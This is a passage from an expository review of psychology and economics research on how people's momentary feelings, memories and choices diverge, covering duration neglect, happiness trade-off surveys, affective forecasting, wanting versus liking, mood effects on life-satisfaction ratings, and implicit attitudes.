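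People may remember experiences that mix pleasant and unpleasant parts differently from a steady pain. Li and Lapate showed 60 students sequences of short pleasant and unpleasant clips, mixed within each sequence, and found a peak-end effect but no duration neglect. Each sequence lasted about half a minute at most, so the students had little to forget. But the parent's evening also mixed pleasant and unpleasant feelings, so the result is a reason not to assume that people remember such an evening as they remember a colonoscopy.

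### Would you go again?

Even an inaccurate memory can be a good guide to what someone will do next. In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) studied 41 American students who took a holiday of 4 to 11 days. Beforehand, the students predicted how much they would enjoy it. During it, they carried handheld computers that prompted them to record how they felt at seven random times a day. A few days after returning, and again after four weeks, they reported how they remembered the holiday. About a week later, they rated how much they would like to take the same holiday again, given what they now knew.

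The students predicted and remembered both more positive and more negative feeling than they reported during the holiday. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that when people think about a holiday beforehand or afterwards, they leave out the long neutral stretches, such as waiting for a bus. The students' expectations also influenced what they remembered, beyond the effect of what they had felt at the time.

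Students who had felt better during the holiday were more inclined to repeat it. But when the researchers analysed predicted, momentary and remembered experience together, only remembered experience directly predicted the wish to go again. This was true even though the momentary scores should have been more reliable, because each combined dozens of reports. Momentary feelings were closely related to what the students remembered, so they seem to have affected the wish through memory.

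With only 41 students, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect of momentary feelings. The memory questions also had an advantage as predictors because the students answered them after the holiday, as they did the question about going again. Someone who had since fallen out with a travelling companion might have given low answers to both. Wanting to repeat a holiday also doesn't mean that someone will book one.

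The colonoscopy trial had a larger sample and recorded whether patients returned. Their pain ratings during the procedure did not significantly predict whether they did, but their memories of it did. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45 per cent returned, compared with 64 per cent of those who ranked it least bad. Neither study randomly assigned people's memories, so some other difference between people could have affected both their memories and their behaviour.

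If choices do follow memory, then a person's choice to repeat an experience does little to confirm that their memory of it is accurate. The cold-water students' choices closely matched their memories, and both favoured the trial with more pain. A researcher who treats memory and choice as independent evidence against a momentary feeling would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Is duration neglect a mistake?

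Kahneman's case for adding up moments begins with a person who needs painful injections every day. Most people would agree that nine injections are worse than seven, and that the difference is the pain of the eighth and ninth. Fredrickson and Kahneman argue that anyone who accepts this has already accepted that suffering adds up. The same reasoning applies to continuous pain if we divide it into short enough intervals. Adding a painful moment to an episode must therefore make it worse. The students who chose the longer cold-water trial broke this rule.

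Kahneman and colleagues considered whether the students had a good reason for their choice, but found no sign of one in the students' comments. The researchers believe that after 60 seconds with a hand in the water, a student would choose a dry towel over 30 more seconds in slightly warmer water. On this view, the students trusted a memory that left out the pain's duration, rather than judging that a better memory was worth the extra pain.

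Calling this a mistake is harder to justify than it seems. Wirtz and colleagues note that people in the cold-water experiment still preferred the trial they remembered as less painful, even after researchers had explained the difference. Kahneman and colleagues themselves raise a similar problem for doctors. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure, but patients who had experienced both versions would probably choose the longer one. People usually give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description, but here the experience has produced a misleading memory. Kahneman and colleagues don't say which preference a doctor should follow.

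Ariely and Loewenstein defend duration neglect as a useful way to store information. Someone who remembers how bad an hour of dental work feels can apply that memory to an appointment of any length. If the memory already included the length of the last appointment, they would have to remove its effect before thinking about the next one. Neglecting duration causes trouble only when people don't know how long the next episode will last, can't control its length, and could have predicted it from the last one. Ariely and Loewenstein think this combination is rare. Four experts told them that the length of a patient's last colonoscopy does little to predict the length of the next. If so, a patient who ignores it when deciding whether to return makes no mistake. Kahneman replies that people often rely on the stored impression without correcting for duration, and so make choices they wouldn't want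 to make.

Both sides of that argument assume that a longer pain is worse, other things being equal. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher David Velleman questions the more basic idea that the value of a period of life is the sum of the values of its moments. He compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by many happy years. One divorces and happens to find a better partner, while the other works through the trouble and is later happy because of what the couple learned. Velleman thinks the second life is better even if the moments are equally good, because its bad years were not wasted. Later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, which a sum of momentary feelings can't include.

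Someone who defends adding up moments could reply, as Kahneman does about the order of experiences, that any such difference will show in how people feel. The divorced person might regret the wasted years, which would lower their total. But even if they never thought about the first marriage again and the totals were equal, many people would still rather have had the second life, so they must care about something besides the total. Velleman is writing about what is good for a person, but the example is at least as strong when the question is what people value.

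The injections suit Kahneman's argument because they are interchangeable, and the eighth doesn't change the meaning of the first seven. Likewise, the last 30 seconds of cold water neither taught the students anything nor made the first minute worthwhile. Velleman's argument therefore gives no reason to think that the students chose well. It applies much better to a marriage, a friendship or a difficult piece of work. Kahneman accepts at least part of this. In their joint paper, he, Ariely and Loewenstein agree that the most important feature of many experiences may be what gave them meaning, such as a marriage proposal during a trip.

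A good memory of a mixed experience could therefore come from duration neglect or from what the experience meant to the person. Suppose the parent fondly remembers the evening with the child because it ended with the child asleep on their shoulder, and a friend reminds them that they were irritable for most of it. If the parent then says the evening wasn't so pleasant after all, they had probably neglected duration. They might still call it the most worthwhile part of the day, and the reminder would be no reason to think them wrong, because they weren't claiming to have enjoyed most of it.

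## Surveys of choices and trade-offs

Most of the students who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial believed that it had hurt less, so they were trying to choose the more comfortable option. But people sometimes choose things that they expect to enjoy less. Economists have measured how often by asking people which of two options would make them happier and which they would choose.

### Sleep or money

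Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people questions about trade-offs. The respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario offers two similar jobs. The first pays $80,000 a year and allows about seven and a half hours of sleep a night. The second pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only about six hours of sleep.

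Across all 13 scenarios, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 per cent of the time. The exceptions mostly went in one direction. In the representative sample, 7 per cent chose more money even though they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. In all seven scenarios that set more money against something else, such as time with friends or a shorter commute, money counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of happiness.

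The Cornell students faced the widest range of decisions. The table leaves out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| First option or second option | Chose the happier option | Happier with first, chose second | Happier with second, chose first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| Going home for Thanksgiving or saving the fare | 83% | 12% | 5% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 23% | 1% |
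| Sociable college or highly selective college | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | 62% | 35% | 3% |

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method. Both were free and ready to eat, so little besides enjoyment was at stake. If students had often chosen the fruit they expected to make them less happy, that would have suggested a fault in the questions. The scenarios about Thanksgiving, college and careers came from decisions that other students had listed as important. Expected happiness was an excellent predictor of which fruit a student would choose, but a much poorer predictor of which career.

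The overall figure of 83 per cent also depends on which options the researchers offered, since someone who chooses the happier option at one salary may give it up at another. In a longer working paper on the same surveys, Benjamin and colleagues describe a choice between earning $40,000 as an artist with a lasting legacy and earning more as a commercial artist without one. Only 3 per cent of people chose against their expected happiness when the commercial job paid $42,000, compared with 17 per cent when it paid $80,000.

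To find out what else the students cared about, the researchers asked them to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Their estimates for all ten student scenarios together come to roughly this:

strength of choice ≈ 0.46 × own happiness + 0.12 × purpose + 0.08 × control over life + 0.08 × family's happiness + 0.06 × social status + smaller terms

Students rated each aspect on a seven-point scale. A one-point advantage in happiness went with about the same shift in choice as a four-point advantage in purpose. Happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41 per cent. The other aspects added more in the decision between an interest and a career, raising the figure from 24 to 37 per cent.

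The exact weights are somewhat uncertain. When students answered the questions about choice, happiness and the other aspects in three separate rounds, the weight on happiness fell to 0.31, and in one version the weight on purpose rose to 0.27. People may try to make their answers consistent when they answer questions side by side. The surveys are good evidence that students cared about both happiness and purpose, but weak evidence about how much of one they would give up for the other.

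In Denver, some people answered a question about life satisfaction instead of happiness. Their choices went against expected satisfaction 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for each of the two questions about happiness. Answers to the more evaluative question matched what people would choose somewhat more often.

### Where to train as a doctor

These scenarios were hypothetical. For *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the same four economists studied a real decision. They surveyed 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospital programmes where they wanted to do their residency, the years of training that follow medical school. A national system matches students to programmes using both sides' rankings, and its design gives students almost no reason to misreport their preferences. The students had thought about the decision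 for months, and they answered the survey before they knew the result.

For each of their top four programmes, students predicted how happy they would feel on a typical day and how satisfied they would be with their lives. They also rated features such as prestige from 1 to 100. The table shows the chance, based on the economists' estimates, that a programme ranks above another that is rated 20 points lower on one feature and is otherwise identical.

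| Feature that is 20 points better | Ranked higher | Expected to feel happier | Expected to be more satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige and status | 62% | 50% | 53% |
| Desirability for one's partner | 63% | 52% | 53% |
| Career prospects | 65% | 54% | 59% |
| Location | 58% | 52% | 58% |
| Social life | 58% | 66% | 63% |

Prestige made students more likely to prefer a programme but no more likely to expect to be happy there. They also gave a partner's wishes more weight, and social life less, when ranking programmes than when predicting their own happiness. A student who wanted only to feel good during the residency would have given more weight to social life and less to prestige.

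The economists tested whether the students were accepting a few hard years in return for a happier career. They asked how happy the students expected to be in their first ten years of work, in the rest of their career and in retirement, then combined the predictions for all four periods using whatever weights best predicted the rankings. The combination still implied quite different trade-offs from the rankings themselves. Four broad predictions summarize a lifetime only crudely, but they give little support to the idea that the students were just postponing their happiness.

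Unpleasant feelings predicted preferences especially poorly. When a student expected two programmes to differ in stress, that difference predicted which one they preferred only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Expected happiness predicted the preference 71 per cent of the time, and a rating of one's life on a ladder from worst to best predicted it 80 per cent of the time.

These success rates can be high even though the trade-offs differed so much, because some programmes are better than others in most respects and almost any measure will rank them higher. Happiness and choice point to different programmes when a student has to give up one good thing for another, which is also when an observer most needs to know what the student cares about.

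The students had submitted their rankings a median of 11 days earlier, and some may have adjusted their predictions to justify those rankings. That would have made the two agree too closely, so the real gap between them could be wider.

### A million small choices

In a much larger survey, *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) covered 126 aspects of well-being instead of twelve, and collected over a million hypothetical choices from 3,358 people online. Participants rated aspects of their present lives from 0 to 100, and chose between small improvements in different aspects. The economists used these choices to estimate each aspect's marginal utility, which is how much one more point of it is worth relative to one more point of something else.

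In January 2024, Benjamin and colleagues presented a list of the ten highest-ranked aspects of well-being. The health of participants' children came first, followed by the health of their partner, the health of their parents and siblings, the people most important to them still being alive, and their children being able to live happy lives. The other five also concerned family or loved ones. "The happiness of you and your family" came eighth, but no aspect in the top ten was about the participant's own feelings alone. The researchers conclude that modern theories of well-being may overemphasise happiness and life satisfaction, and undervalue family well-being, financial security and health.

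An earlier survey by some of the same researchers gave more weight to happiness. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) estimated high marginal utilities for happiness and life satisfaction, and for family, health, security, values and freedoms. Yet *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*, a UCLA Anderson Review article about this research, reports that feeling happy did not rank particularly high and that anxiety barely mattered. Among the Cornell students, own happiness ranked first of the 12 aspects, but the list didn't include the health of one's children, and few students have children. The rank of happiness evidently depends on who answers and which other aspects are listed.

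The economists checked their 2025 estimates against other ways of estimating preferences. They had run a similar check at Cornell, asking students how many minutes a week they would spend to improve each aspect of their lives by one point out of ten. Happiness again came first, averaging 69 minutes, and the answers for all 12 aspects had a correlation of 0.67 with the scenario estimates. Without happiness, the correlation was 0.49 and could have been due to chance. Such checks can show that people answer consistently, but not that they would act on their answers. The reported sample for the larger survey also differs between versions of the paper. Another abstract of *What Do People Want?* gives 896 respondents and over half a million choices.

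People may care a lot about happiness as a whole even if its marginal utility is low. Someone who already rates their happiness at 90 may prefer an extra point of financial security, and people's present ratings did explain a significant part of the differences between them. People give happiness more weight when they choose between entire lives. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier survey in which people chose between lives that were high in one respect and low in another. Between 59 and 69 per cent of British respondents preferred a life high in subjective well-being to one high in family, depending on whether the question mentioned happiness, satisfaction or feeling worthwhile. Only 29 to 43 per cent preferred it to a life of good health.

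People's preferences also vary widely around the averages. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues found large differences in preferences within demographic groups but not between them, so someone who knows only a person's age and sex would learn little from these surveys about what that person wants.

### Patients and bad forecasts

A psychologist might object that people choose against their feelings because they predict them badly. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, who study how people predict their own feelings (affective forecasting), found that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them. People imagine the event but forget the rest of their lives, and they underestimate how well they can come to terms with misfortune. If this explains why a choice conflicts with later feelings, the choice reflects a mistaken prediction rather than a further value.

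*Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis et al., 2005) studied the dialysis patients mentioned earlier, whose average mood was similar to that of healthy people. Healthy people asked to imagine being on dialysis predicted a worse mood than the patients had. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in mood between patients and healthy people, but people who dread kidney failure because they expect constant misery are probably wrong about the misery. They may still have good reasons to avoid kidney failure, such as wanting to travel freely or live longer.

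In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues surveyed people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. These patients reported being about as happy as former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. Yet they said they would give up some of their remaining years to be rid of the colostomy, so a wish to live longer can't explain their preference.

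The patients may have cared about privacy or control over their bodies in ways that their mood did not reflect. But they may also have overestimated how much better they would feel without a colostomy, since they had to remember or imagine life without one. Former patients had more recent experience of both, and they rated life with a colostomy as worse than current patients did. They may have been right about what they had lost, or they may have remembered the condition as worse than it was. The study therefore shows that the patients' feelings and preferences differed, but it does not rule out that they mispredicted how they would feel.

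Mistaken predictions of happiness can't explain the gap measured in the student surveys. Suppose a medical student wrongly believes that a famous hospital will make them happy. They will rank it higher, and they will also predict more happiness there. Because the error affects both answers, something else, such as another goal, must explain why prestige mattered for the ranking but not for the prediction.

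The students' choices may still have matched their actual future happiness better than their predictions did. The economists think this unlikely, because errors in the predictions would have to cancel out the sacrifices the students were deliberately making. They cite research by Elizabeth Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert in which students underestimated how much social life would affect their happiness in university housing. If medical students make the same mistake, they give social life too little weight in their predictions and even less in their rankings, so their choices are further than their predictions from what would make them happiest.

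Another way to avoid the problem is to tell people how they would feel. Adler and colleagues asked roughly 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between two lives of equal length, such as a happy life in poor physical health and an unhappy life in excellent health. About half of the choices favoured the life with higher well-being, so many people preferred health even when told they would be unhappy.

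Some participants may not have believed that they could be both ill and happy, so the researchers told a random half that many people with a chronic illness or disability adapt and live fulfilling lives. This made them somewhat more likely to choose the happy life, but participants' own health had a much larger effect, with healthier people more likely to choose health. A short text may not overcome a lifelong assumption, but it should have had a larger effect if disbelief were the main reason people chose health.

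None of these designs rules out mistakes in how people weigh what they correctly foresee. Christopher Hsee and colleagues argue that people often know which option they would enjoy more, but give too much weight to things that look objective, such as a salary. When the Cornell researchers asked students about the cases where they had chosen against their expected happiness, only 7 per cent called them mistakes, though 23 per cent thought they would regret them. The researchers also asked people which option they would want themselves to choose, and this differed from their choice 28 per cent of the time. Purpose and the other aspects still influenced choices when the researchers left out those cases, which might reflect weak self-control. Weak self-control is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between choices and expected happiness, although someone who overvalues a salary might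 not notice the error on reflection either.

### Wanting to feel angry

People also have preferences about which emotions they feel, and they don't always prefer pleasant ones. For *The Secret to Happiness* (2017), Maya Tamir, Shalom Schwartz and colleagues asked students in eight countries which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Most wanted more pleasant emotions, but about a tenth wanted to feel more anger, hatred or similar emotions than they did. Tamir gives the example of a person who reads about child abuse and thinks they should be angrier than they are.

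Bad forecasting is a less natural explanation here, because the question is about the emotion and not about an event that might cause it. Someone might want to be angry only because anger will help them confront a dishonest landlord. The reader of the story about child abuse wants to be angry because they think the abuse deserves anger, which is close to what Scheffler means by experiencing an emotion as fitting. If they become angry, their moment utility will fall, but they will be reacting as they think they should.

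Tamir and colleagues also found that people whose emotions were closer to the ones they wanted were more satisfied with their lives, even when they wanted unpleasant emotions. This is a correlation, and satisfied people may be more inclined to approve of whatever they feel. Still, the finding suggests that an observer should find out whether a person wants an unpleasant feeling before assuming they would rather not have it.

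### When choosing is itself unpleasant

Choices can also mislead because choosing itself produces emotions. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) describes Norma, who must divide some money between herself and a friend. Norma is selfish and would love someone else to give her all of it. But she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing, so she always divides the money equally. An observer would conclude that she prefers an equal division. If the observer asked whether she would like to hand the decision to someone who would give her everything, she would refuse, because she would feel responsible for that too.

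More choices would not solve the problem. Suppose that Norma's well-being is U(X, x), where X is the set of options open to her and x is the one she picks. Now add any amount W(X) that depends only on the set:

Ũ(X, x) = U(X, x) + W(X)

The pleasure or torment of having to decide makes every option in the set better or worse by the same amount, so it doesn't change which option is best. Norma would make exactly the same choices either way, so her choices can't show whether she would be better off if someone else decided.

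To get around this, Bernheim and colleagues asked participants in an online experiment to predict the feelings that different divisions of money would produce, such as guilt or satisfaction with the amount. They used the participants' choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered, then compared divisions that participants chose with the same divisions chosen by a computer. By this measure, participants were better off with any given division when the computer chose it, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions, so their choices had exaggerated how much they wanted an equal outcome. Ratings of happiness and satisfaction were also not enough on their own, since other feelings helped to predict choices even after the researchers accounted for those two.

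In separate surveys, people said that negative emotions made them avoid important decisions about their finances, health and careers. Someone who puts off planning for retirement may care deeply about retirement but dread the paperwork. In such cases, a record of how the person feels while deciding would help an observer interpret the choice. Momentary reactions can therefore conflict with choices, but they can also correct the conclusions an observer draws from those choices.

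This method relies on people's predictions of their feelings, which may be wrong. It also values outcomes only through the mental states they produce, so it does not easily account for a participant who wants their partner to have the money whether or not this ever makes the participant feel good. It is also debatable whether guilt distorts a choice at all. Norma is selfish by stipulation, so her guilt hides what she really wants, but a real person may feel guilty about taking everything because they value fairness. That person might be dismayed to learn that a computer had taken the money from their friend on their behalf.

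## Laboratory and brain studies of why feeling and evaluation separate

Norma's guilt made her choices differ from what she wanted. Laboratory studies have found a separation between pursuit and enjoyment that doesn't depend on guilt or dread of deciding. Animals and people sometimes work harder for something without enjoying it more, or stop pursuing something they still enjoy.

### Wanting without liking

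In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge shared this view until he tested it on rats. He needed a sign of pleasure that didn't depend on whether the rat went after the food, so he used its facial reactions. Rats, like human babies and apes, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Experimenters put liquid directly into the animal's mouth because how much an animal chooses to eat depends on its motivation to approach food as well as on how good the food tastes, as *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains.

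*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two brain regions, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or sought any other reward of their own accord, but they still showed the normal signs of liking sweet liquid when it entered their mouths. The signs weren't fixed reflexes, because the rats gaped at the same taste after being trained to dislike it. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue or eat more food, but they showed no more signs of liking it.

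A rat's face may not reliably show its pleasure, but people can report theirs. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which drugs or diets that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted a reward but not how much they liked it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards in general. If such a patient stops asking for chocolate, an observer who relies on choices will wrongly conclude that the patient no longer enjoys it. The patient's reaction while eating chocolate would show that they still do.

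Robinson and Berridge use the term "incentive salience" for the motivation that dopamine provides, a pull towards a reward and towards the sights, places and thoughts a person has learned to associate with it. They propose that in vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system overreact to these cues for months or years. Wanting then increases while liking stays the same or declines, which would explain why people relapse long after withdrawal has ended.

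People can be drawn to a reward without noticing it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too small for them to feel. They pressed the cocaine button more, but reported that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried them equally.

When people do notice it, they call it craving, which is itself a momentary reaction. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which each one-unit increase in measures of craving and exposure to cues went with more than double the odds of later drug use. Craving is therefore good evidence of what someone will do, but poor evidence of what they value, since many people who relapse sincerely want to quit. Craving also depends heavily on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, and start to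 feel it as landing approaches.

Other researchers explain addiction by the distress of withdrawal, by habit or by weakened self-control. If people take a drug mainly for relief, their behaviour does follow their feelings. Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs for relief, but point out that some relapse without distress. They doubt that habit is the main cause, because finding money and a dealer every day takes ingenuity. They also accept that weakened self-control contributes. Their theory covers only some users, since most people who try heroin don't become addicted.

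It is less clear how often wanting and liking separate in everyday life. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* treats the separation as an exception that often involves artificial interference with dopamine or a condition such as addiction. By contrast, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that it is built into the brain. Pleasure depends on a few small, easily disrupted areas and wanting on a large, robust system, which may be why intense desires are more common than intense pleasures. In the strongest experiments, though, researchers removed or boosted dopamine. Without such interference, a healthy person who takes a second helping probably likes the food.

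### Moods and life satisfaction

A feeling can also mislead when something other than the thing being judged caused it. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore published the best-known experiments on such incidental affect in 1983, in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They had 61 students sit in a small, dark, soundproofed room, describe a happy or a sad event, and then rate their satisfaction with life. Students in a bad mood reported less satisfaction, unless the experimenters had warned them that the room made people tense and depressed. The warned students could blame the room for their mood, so they did not treat it as information about their lives.

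In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. Average life satisfaction was 6.57 out of 10 on sunny days and 4.86 on rainy ones. The difference disappeared when the interviewer, who pretended to be calling from out of town, first asked about the weather.

Schwarz and Clore (2003) explain in *Mood as Information* that people often judge something by asking themselves how they feel about it, and mistake their present mood for a reaction to it. Specific emotions should mislead people less, because angry people usually know what they are angry about. The risk increases after the anger fades into an irritable mood with no obvious source, which a parent may then blame on the child.

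Later work has not supported a weather effect as large as the original one. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, points out that a gap of 1.7 points is larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed. Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2012), in *Subjective Well-Being*, matched answers from a large Australian survey to the weather near each person's home at about the time of the interview. The survey questioned the same people repeatedly, so they could compare each person's answers across interviews. The table gives some of their estimates.

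| Change | Effect on life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| Sunnier than average by one standard deviation | +0.012 |
| Less windy than average by one standard deviation (women) | +0.026 |
| Acquiring a mild disability | −0.055 |
| Being unemployed rather than employed | −0.203 |
| Moving from the worst weather in the data to the best | +0.32 |

Even the most extreme contrast in weather has less than a fifth of the effect that Schwarz and Clore reported, and an ordinary change has about a hundredth. Simonsohn describes the Australian result as basically zero, although Feddersen and colleagues found statistically significant effects. Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad also report a significant effect in Canadian surveys (*The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction*). Dolan (2025) reports a small effect in interviews with nearly 30,000 people in China (*Can sunshine make you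 happier?*). The analysis of a million Americans mentioned earlier found no reliable effect, even on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days.

An effect of 0.02 points hardly matters in one person's rating of their life, but it could matter in a comparison of large groups, because major events don't change average life satisfaction very much either. Feddersen and colleagues estimate that an ordinary change in the weather has about the same effect as doubling someone's income. The weather had almost no effect on satisfaction with particular things, such as a job, health or free time, and its effect on life satisfaction shrank as people became used to the survey. People seem to draw on their mood mainly when a question is broad and unfamiliar.

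Weather is a weak test of the theory, however, because it barely changes most people's moods. *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being* (Yap, Wortman and colleagues, 2017) reports nine replications with a total of about 2,000 people, including experiments that put people in a good or bad mood. In most of them, mood had no significant effect on life satisfaction, and the significant effects were much smaller than in the early research. Mood may still influence how people rate their lives, but probably not by much.

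### Disgust and moral judgement

Psychologists have also tested whether incidental disgust, caused by a bad smell, a bitter drink or an unpleasant film, makes people condemn wrongdoing more harshly. This is a separate question from the philosophers' dispute about whether disgust at an act reveals anything wrong with it.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 such experiments. Disgust made judgements harsher by 0.11 standard deviations on average. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen other participant about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones. After Landy and Goodwin adjusted for studies that seemed to be missing from the published literature, the effect was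 −0.01. They regard 0.11 as an upper limit because many of the experiments had flaws.

Disgusting tastes and smells had larger effects than pictures did, so they seemed the most promising place to find a real one. In the best-known experiment on taste, 57 people drank a bitter herbal mixture, fruit punch or water before judging acts such as shoplifting and eating one's dead dog. Judgements were 1.09 standard deviations harsher after the bitter drink than after water. In *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies. The combined effects were smaller than the original ones, and none was clearly different from zero. In a separate analysis, people who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly than those who had water, but not than those who had fruit punch. If disgust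 were responsible, they should have been harsher than both groups.

A lasting tendency to feel disgust is more closely related to moral judgement than incidental disgust is. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found an average correlation of 0.23 between how easily people feel disgust and how harshly they judge. This accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in judgements, compared with 0.3 per cent for incidental disgust in Landy and Goodwin's analysis. The correlation doesn't show that disgust causes harsher judgement. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may notice more bad hygiene, and so feel disgusted more often.

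In these experiments, passing feelings changed considered judgements very little. The experiments didn't measure how much of a momentary reaction is incidental. The failed replications are therefore reassuring for researchers who rely on judgements, but they don't make momentary reactions any easier to interpret.

### When people explain their preferences

Asking people to reason about their preferences can also make their judgements worse. In the first study in Wilson and Schooler (1991), *Thinking too much*, 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. The ratings of those who had first analysed why they felt as they did had an average correlation of 0.11 with expert ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students. In the second study, 243 students chose college courses, and the choices of those who analysed their reasons also agreed less with expert opinion.

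The psychologists' explanation is that people don't fully know what causes their preferences, so they list reasons that are easy to put into words. Someone who likes a jam may be able to say only that it is lumpy, and then talk themselves out of liking it.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for what a student values, because someone can reasonably prefer a jam that experts dislike. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that people who have thought about their reasons might have better-informed attitudes, so they let students choose a poster to take home and asked weeks later how satisfied they were. Students who had analysed their reasons chose differently and were less satisfied than those who had not. This is better evidence because the standard was the students' own later opinion.

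Halberstadt and Levine (1999) found a similar effect in basketball fans, who predicted the results of coming games less accurately after analysing their reasons. Later research, however, has not supported the bolder claim that people make better complex choices when distracted from thinking about them. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) saw no such advantage in a large replication, and their meta-analysis found that earlier positive results came mainly from small studies.

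None of this work compares feeling directly with judgement. The students who did not analyse their reasons also gave considered ratings of the jams, but did not have to defend them. The results give a reason to be wary of making people justify a preference, but a much weaker reason to ignore what they say they prefer.

### Newlyweds and gamblers

James McNulty and colleagues (2013), in *Though They May Be Unaware, Newlyweds Implicitly Know Whether Their Marriage Will Be Satisfying*, compared automatic reactions with stated views more directly. They asked 135 newly married couples to describe their marriages and measured the spouses' automatic reactions to each other. Each participant saw a photograph of their spouse for a third of a second, then sorted words as positive or negative. People who react positively to the photograph tend to be quicker with positive words and slower with negative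 ones.

The couples reported their marital satisfaction every six months for four years. Those with more positive automatic reactions were less likely to become dissatisfied, but the views that couples stated at the start did not predict how their satisfaction changed. Newlyweds have strong reasons to believe that they married well, and a test of reaction speed is less open to wishful thinking.

However, nearly all newlyweds describe their marriages favourably, so their stated views may have differed too little to predict anything. The outcome being predicted was also a stated view, since it was what spouses later said about their marriages. The automatic reaction was useful because it predicted a judgement the couple had not yet reached.

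Other studies support the finding without repeating it exactly. In *Assessing the Seeds of Relationship Decay*, Lee, Rogge and Reis (2010) spent a year following 222 people in relationships. Those with less positive automatic reactions to their partners were more likely to break up, even after controlling for their stated views. McNulty and colleagues (2017) later ran an experiment that repeatedly showed spouses their partner's face paired with pleasant or neutral images. The pleasant pairings improved their automatic reactions, which predicted greater satisfaction. This suggests that automatic reactions can influence a marriage, but it also shows that pictures unrelated to the partner can change them.

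Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016), in *Models of Affective Decision Making*, tested whether people's feelings predict their choices about gambles. Participants reported how they felt, or expected to feel, about winning and losing various sums. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how strongly each person's feelings responded to money, and then to predict whether that person would choose a gamble or a safer option. These predictions were better than those of standard models based on the sums alone.

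People often turn down an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, and psychologists had assumed that this is because the loss feels worse than the gain feels good. Charpentier and colleagues found no such difference in the feelings, but people gave their feelings about losses more weight when they chose. In an invented example, someone rates a £10 win as +3 and a £10 loss as −3. If the loss counts one and a half times as much in the decision, it weighs −4.5 against the win's +3, and the person turns the gamble down. An observer who knew only the two ratings would have expected the person to be indifferent.

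This study compared feelings with sums of money rather than with people's considered opinions of the gambles. It therefore shows that feelings add information about choices, but not that they tell us more about choices than judgement does. It is also a single study of modest size, using simple gambles with immediate results.

### Forecasting markets from brain activity

Brian Knutson, Alexander Genevsky and colleagues have used brain activity in small groups to forecast the behaviour of many other people. For *When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017), a small group viewed appeals from a crowdfunding website and decided whether to contribute while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The group's average activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast which projects would reach their funding goals online weeks later, but their decisions did not. In *Brain Activity Forecasts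 Video Engagement in an Internet Attention Market* (2020), Tong, Acikalin and colleagues found that brain activity in the first few seconds of a video helped to forecast how much people watched it online, while the participants' own viewing choices did not.

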